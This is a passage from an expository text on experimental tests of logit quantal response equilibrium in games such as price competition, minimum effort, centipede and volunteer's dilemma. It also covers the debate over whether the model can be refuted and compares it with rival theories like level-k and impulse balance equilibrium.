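The first term is the revenue when the rival charges more, and the second is the revenue from matching a rival that charges less. The slope is 1 − F(x) − (1 − α)x f(x). A small price rise earns a little more if the rival's price is higher, but it risks going above the rival's price and losing 1 − α units of sales. Each firm wants to undercut the other for any α below 1, so the Nash price is 60 in every treatment.

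| | Dearer firm sells 0.2 | Dearer firm sells 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash price | 60 | 60 |
| Logit average, λ = 0.12 | 78 | 128 |
| Observed average | 69 | 121 |

The logit averages are 9 and 7 too high, but they come from a different game and were not fitted to these data. The prediction of 128 is well above 110, the average of completely random prices, so noise does more than spread prices out around the Nash price. Each firm's occasional high prices make high prices less risky for the other, which shifts the whole distribution up.

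A single treatment would have been a much weaker test. As λ rises from zero, the predicted average first rises above 110 and later falls towards 60, and Goeree and colleagues concede that some λ could match any average over a wide range. With two treatments, the same λ has to match both averages.

### The cost of effort

Goeree and Holt tested the minimum-effort game, whose Nash equilibria don't depend on the cost of effort. Students played in pairs, each choosing an effort between 110 and 170 (fractions allowed), with payoffs in cents. The cost c of a unit of effort was 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in three others. Each session had ten students, who played ten rounds with randomly changing partners.

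In the first round, efforts were spread over the whole range in both treatments, and a standard test could not distinguish them from uniform random choice. By the fifth round, the treatments had separated. In the last three rounds, every effort in the low-cost sessions was above the midpoint of 140, and almost every effort in the high-cost sessions was below it. Goeree and Holt estimated the noise by dividing the range into one-cent steps and fitting the logit equilibrium to those three rounds. Their estimate was μ = 7.4 cents, with a standard error of 0.5, which is close to the 8.3 cents for the traveler's dilemma.

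They then used μ = 7.4 to predict behavior in two new three-player games. Everyone's benefit depended on the lowest effort in one game, as before, and on the middle effort in the other.

| Game | Cost c | Logit average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, lowest effort (used for the estimate) | 0.25 | 154 | 159 |
| | 0.75 | 126 | 126 |
| Three players, middle effort | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
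| | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

In the three-player game where the lowest effort counted, the predicted efforts were 154 at c = 0.1 and 129 at c = 0.5. The high-cost session ended close to its prediction. In the low-cost session, everybody chose the highest effort in every round after round 7, whereas a logit equilibrium with μ = 7.4 would still have noise in the choices. Sessions where the middle effort counted also moved further in the predicted direction than the model allows. This suggests that noise falls as a group agrees on what to do, which a constant μ can't represent.

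The earlier and better-known experiment by Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil used much larger groups, of 14 to 16 players. When effort was free, 96 per cent chose the highest effort by the last round. When it cost 1/2, more than three quarters chose the lowest. These costs put n × c at 0 and about 7, far on either side of 1, where the low-noise limit switches from high effort to low. Almost any theory that takes the cost of mistakes into account would predict the results of such extreme treatments, so Goeree and Holt's less extreme treatments are more informative.

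### Centipedes and volunteers

Goeree and colleagues fit the power rule rather than logit to the centipede game, with a single exponent of 1.16 for both the four-stage and six-stage versions. The table gives the probability of taking at each stage.

| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Stage 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, observed | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.75 | | |
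| Four stages, fitted | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.69 | | |
| Six stages, observed | 0.007 | 0.065 | 0.21 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Six stages, fitted | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The fitted rates of taking rise from stage to stage, as the observed rates do, but the fit is poor in the middle of the table. At the fifth of six stages, the model predicts half the observed rate.

Part of the prediction error comes from the power rule. The last four stages of the long game are the short game with all payoffs multiplied by four. The power rule depends only on payoff ratios, so it predicts the same four probabilities in both games. But subjects took more often in the long game at each of those stages, for instance 53 per cent of the time with three decisions left, compared with 38 per cent in the short game. Higher stakes seem to have made them more precise, as logit predicts. Laury and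 Holt found the opposite, which favoured the power rule, so the choice between the two rules remains open.

A volunteer's dilemma gives a cleaner test, because Nash and logit equilibrium predict opposite effects of group size on the chance that no one volunteers. Everyone in a group gains 0.8 if at least one person volunteers, and each volunteer pays 0.2. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium, people volunteer so much less in larger groups that the chance of having no volunteer rises from 12.5 per cent with three people to 22 per cent with twelve. Logit players sometimes volunteer by mistake, however large the group. At λ = 11, roughly the value that Goeree and colleagues use, the chance of no volunteer is also 12.5 per cent with three people but falls to 7 per cent with twelve. In an experiment by Goeree, Holt and Angela Smith, having no volunteer became steadily rarer as groups grew from three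 to twelve.

In the same experiment, volunteering rates varied between individuals about ten times as much as they would if everyone had the same probability of volunteering. A common λ can therefore describe a group's average well but few of its members. A model in which people also differ in their concern for others, with three parameters instead of one, reproduced the variation.

### Can the model be refuted?

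Haile and colleagues argue that a good fit may provide no evidence about the theory. They prove that quantal response equilibrium can match any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, in any finite game, if the modeller is free to choose the distribution of the payoff shocks. This remains true if the shocks to different actions must be independent, or if they must have the same distribution, but imposing both requirements rules out some choice probabilities.

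The prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 7, 4, 12 and 0 illustrates the proof. Suppose a researcher wants an equilibrium in which both players cooperate 90 per cent of the time. The average payoff from defecting is then 4.9 higher than from cooperating. Suppose also that the payoff from defecting has no shock, while the payoff from cooperating has a shock of +5 with probability 0.9 and −45 with probability 0.1. The shock averages zero, and it makes cooperating the better choice 90 per cent of the time.

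The shocks can have identical distributions too, if they are linked. Suppose the shock to defecting is uniform between −25 and 25. The shock to cooperating is 5 higher than the shock to defecting, or 45 lower if adding 5 would take it above 25. Both shocks are then uniform over the same range, and players again cooperate 90 per cent of the time.

Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly every application assumes independent and identically distributed shocks, as most statistical models of individual choice do. With such shocks, a player choosing between two actions never picks the one with the lower payoff more than half the time. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma must therefore be below 50 per cent. In a symmetric equilibrium of the battle of the sexes, players must yield between 25 and 50 per cent of the time, and the observed rate was 37 per cent. In the effort game with c = 0.6, no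 symmetric equilibrium has a high-effort probability between 0.5 and 0.6. If a player has K actions, these restrictions allow at most 1/K! of all possible outcomes, or one in 24 for four actions.

Haile and colleagues agree that identically distributed shocks give testable predictions. The two sides disagree about how much to trust that assumption. Similar actions may well have similar shocks, and large payoffs may have larger shocks than small ones. Haile and colleagues also show that in some games very few outcomes would contradict logit. McKelvey and Palfrey fitted logit to a zero-sum game with three actions per player, in which one action is so risky that logit players almost never choose it once λ passes a certain value. That leaves only the split between the other two actions to predict, and the free parameter λ can match almost any split in which the better action is chosen at least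 as often, so a good fit in this game is weak evidence for logit.

The objection is strongest against the many papers that report a good fit across several treatments but estimate a new λ for each one. Haile and colleagues cite tests that held the distribution of shocks fixed and got poor results, including a formal rejection in auctions. The price competition and effort-cost experiments avoid the problem by applying one value of λ to new games, and they are much better evidence than a close fit in a single game.

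Haile and colleagues also propose tests that need no formula for the shocks, only the assumption that their distribution stays the same when payoffs change. The researcher uses the observed choice frequencies in each of two games to calculate every action's expected payoff relative to the player's average over all actions, then ranks the actions by how much this figure rose from one game to the other. The player must not choose the most improved action less often, or the two most improved actions less often in total, and so on down the list. In a game with two actions, the player must not choose the one whose advantage grew less often than before. Because the expected payoffs come from the data, the test doesn't require solving for an equilibrium and works on any branch.

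A test of this kind on Ochs's data gives a mixed result. Column's advantage from playing Left rose between the third and fourth blocks, as Row played Up less often, but the share of rounds in which Column played Left fell slightly, from 30.2 to 28.5 per cent. With only four rounds in the last block, the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Rival explanations

In level-k models, players differ in how many steps of reasoning they take. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. Players' beliefs about each other need not be correct. In the price competition game, level-1 players charge about 90 when the higher-priced firm sells 0.2 and 133 when it sells 0.8, and higher levels charge only a little less. Subjects in the first treatment charged 88 on average in the first round, so level-k predicted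 their opening prices better than logit equilibrium did, but it did not predict the later fall in prices.

Capra and colleagues explained the path between the two with a learning model. Each simulated player starts out believing that all prices are equally likely, gives more weight to recent prices, and responds by the logit rule. The simulated prices start high and stay high in one treatment and fall steadily in the other, as the real prices did. Logit equilibrium is therefore best read as a prediction about experienced players. A model of noisy responses to simple beliefs better predicts how people play a game for the first time.

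In 2025 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Griffiths analysed more than 90,000 decisions in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player matrix games. A neural network trained on these decisions predicted choices better than the leading behavioural theories. By examining simpler versions of the network, the researchers found that people's precision and their ability to reason about the other player both depended on how complex the payoff table was. This is further evidence against a λ that stays constant across games. The study covered only first-time play, so it does not test logit equilibrium among experienced players.

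Logit is one of several theories of experienced play. Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura compared five in 2008, using twelve games in which each player has two actions and the only Nash equilibrium is mixed. Groups of eight played each game for 200 rounds. In the first game, subjects in Row's role played Up 7.9 per cent of the time, and those in Column's role played Left 69 per cent of the time. The corresponding frequencies are 9.1 and 90.9 per cent in the Nash equilibrium, and about 4 and 67 per cent in the best-fitting logit equilibrium, which has λ = 1.23.

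Over all twelve games, Selten and Chmura ranked quantal response equilibrium fourth, ahead of Nash equilibrium. They ranked their own impulse balance equilibrium first. In that theory, players are drawn towards whichever action would have done better, and losses affect them more than missed gains. In 2011 Christoph Brunner, Colin Camerer and Jacob Goeree corrected errors in the calculations. Nash equilibrium still came last, but the other four theories fitted about equally well. When they gave the rival theories the same extra weight on losses, those theories did better than impulse balance. It is hard to tell good theories apart using average choice frequencies in such small games.

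M equilibrium, which Goeree and Philippos Louis published in 2021, drops the logit formula and the requirement that beliefs be correct. It assumes only that players choose better actions more often than worse ones, and that their beliefs, even if wrong, rank the actions in the right order. It predicts regions rather than points, and one game can have several separate regions. In experiments, Goeree and Louis found that groups had trouble coordinating in games with one pure Nash equilibrium but several M equilibria.

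### Do equilibria vanish in the laboratory?

The experiments that best support logit provide little evidence about folds, because the games they use have a single logit equilibrium at every noise level, so no equilibrium disappears as the noise changes. These games are the price competition game, the traveler's dilemma, the minimum-effort game with continuous efforts, matching pennies and the centipede game. The experiments do show that noise moves behaviour far from the Nash equilibrium, in a direction and by an amount that one estimated parameter predicts fairly well.

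The effort experiments come closest. Every common effort level is a Nash equilibrium in these games, but the logit model has only one equilibrium. Average efforts settled near the logit prediction. With ten subjects per session and a predicted spread of 12, chance should rarely move a session's average more than about 8 from the prediction, but three of the six sessions missed by more than that.

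| Cost of effort | Session averages, last three rounds | Logit average |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 151, 166, 159 | 154 |
| 3/4 | 131, 112, 135 | 126 |

Goeree and Holt trace the lowest average, 112, to unusually low efforts in that session's first three rounds, which made its members pessimistic about one another. With a unique equilibrium, early rounds should not have such lasting effects. Either ten rounds were too few for groups to forget how they started, or people's beliefs can sustain outcomes that noise eliminates in the model. Two further sessions with twenty rounds showed no drift after about round 7, so more time alone may not remove the differences.

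Experiments on games with two actions give some indirect support. Goeree and Holt cite experiments by Paul Straub in which play usually began near the equilibrium with the highest payoffs and often moved to the risk-dominant one. A fold would produce this pattern if the noise were above the critical level, but so would ordinary best responses starting just on the risk-dominant side of the mixed equilibrium. *Stability of mixed-strategy-based iterative logit quantal response dynamics in game theory* compares published data with only those logit equilibria that repeated noisy response can reach. For certain games, these predict better than the full set of logit equilibria does. This is some evidence against the middle equilibria, but not evidence about the noise level at which any equilibrium disappears.

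A direct test would change the noise and look for a jump in behavior. Experimenters can't set λ, but under logit, changing the stakes has the same effect. Take the effort game with c = 0.6 and suppose subjects have the precision estimated in the traveler's dilemma, λ = 0.12 when payoffs are measured in cents. If one unit of payoff is worth a dollar, λ is 12 per unit, and a group that starts at high effort should stay there, choosing it 99 per cent of the time. If a unit is worth 50 cents, λ is 6, and the only logit equilibrium has 3 per cent high effort. The high-effort equilibrium disappears at a fold, where a unit is worth about 57 cents.

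Unlike the logit rule, the power rule, applied after adding a constant to make all payoffs positive, predicts no change when the stakes and the constant shrink in the same proportion. For the test to work, groups would have to start at high effort, perhaps after some rounds with a low cost of effort. They should then play at one stake long enough to settle before the experimenter lowers it. Each group would count as only one observation, because its members' choices depend on one another.
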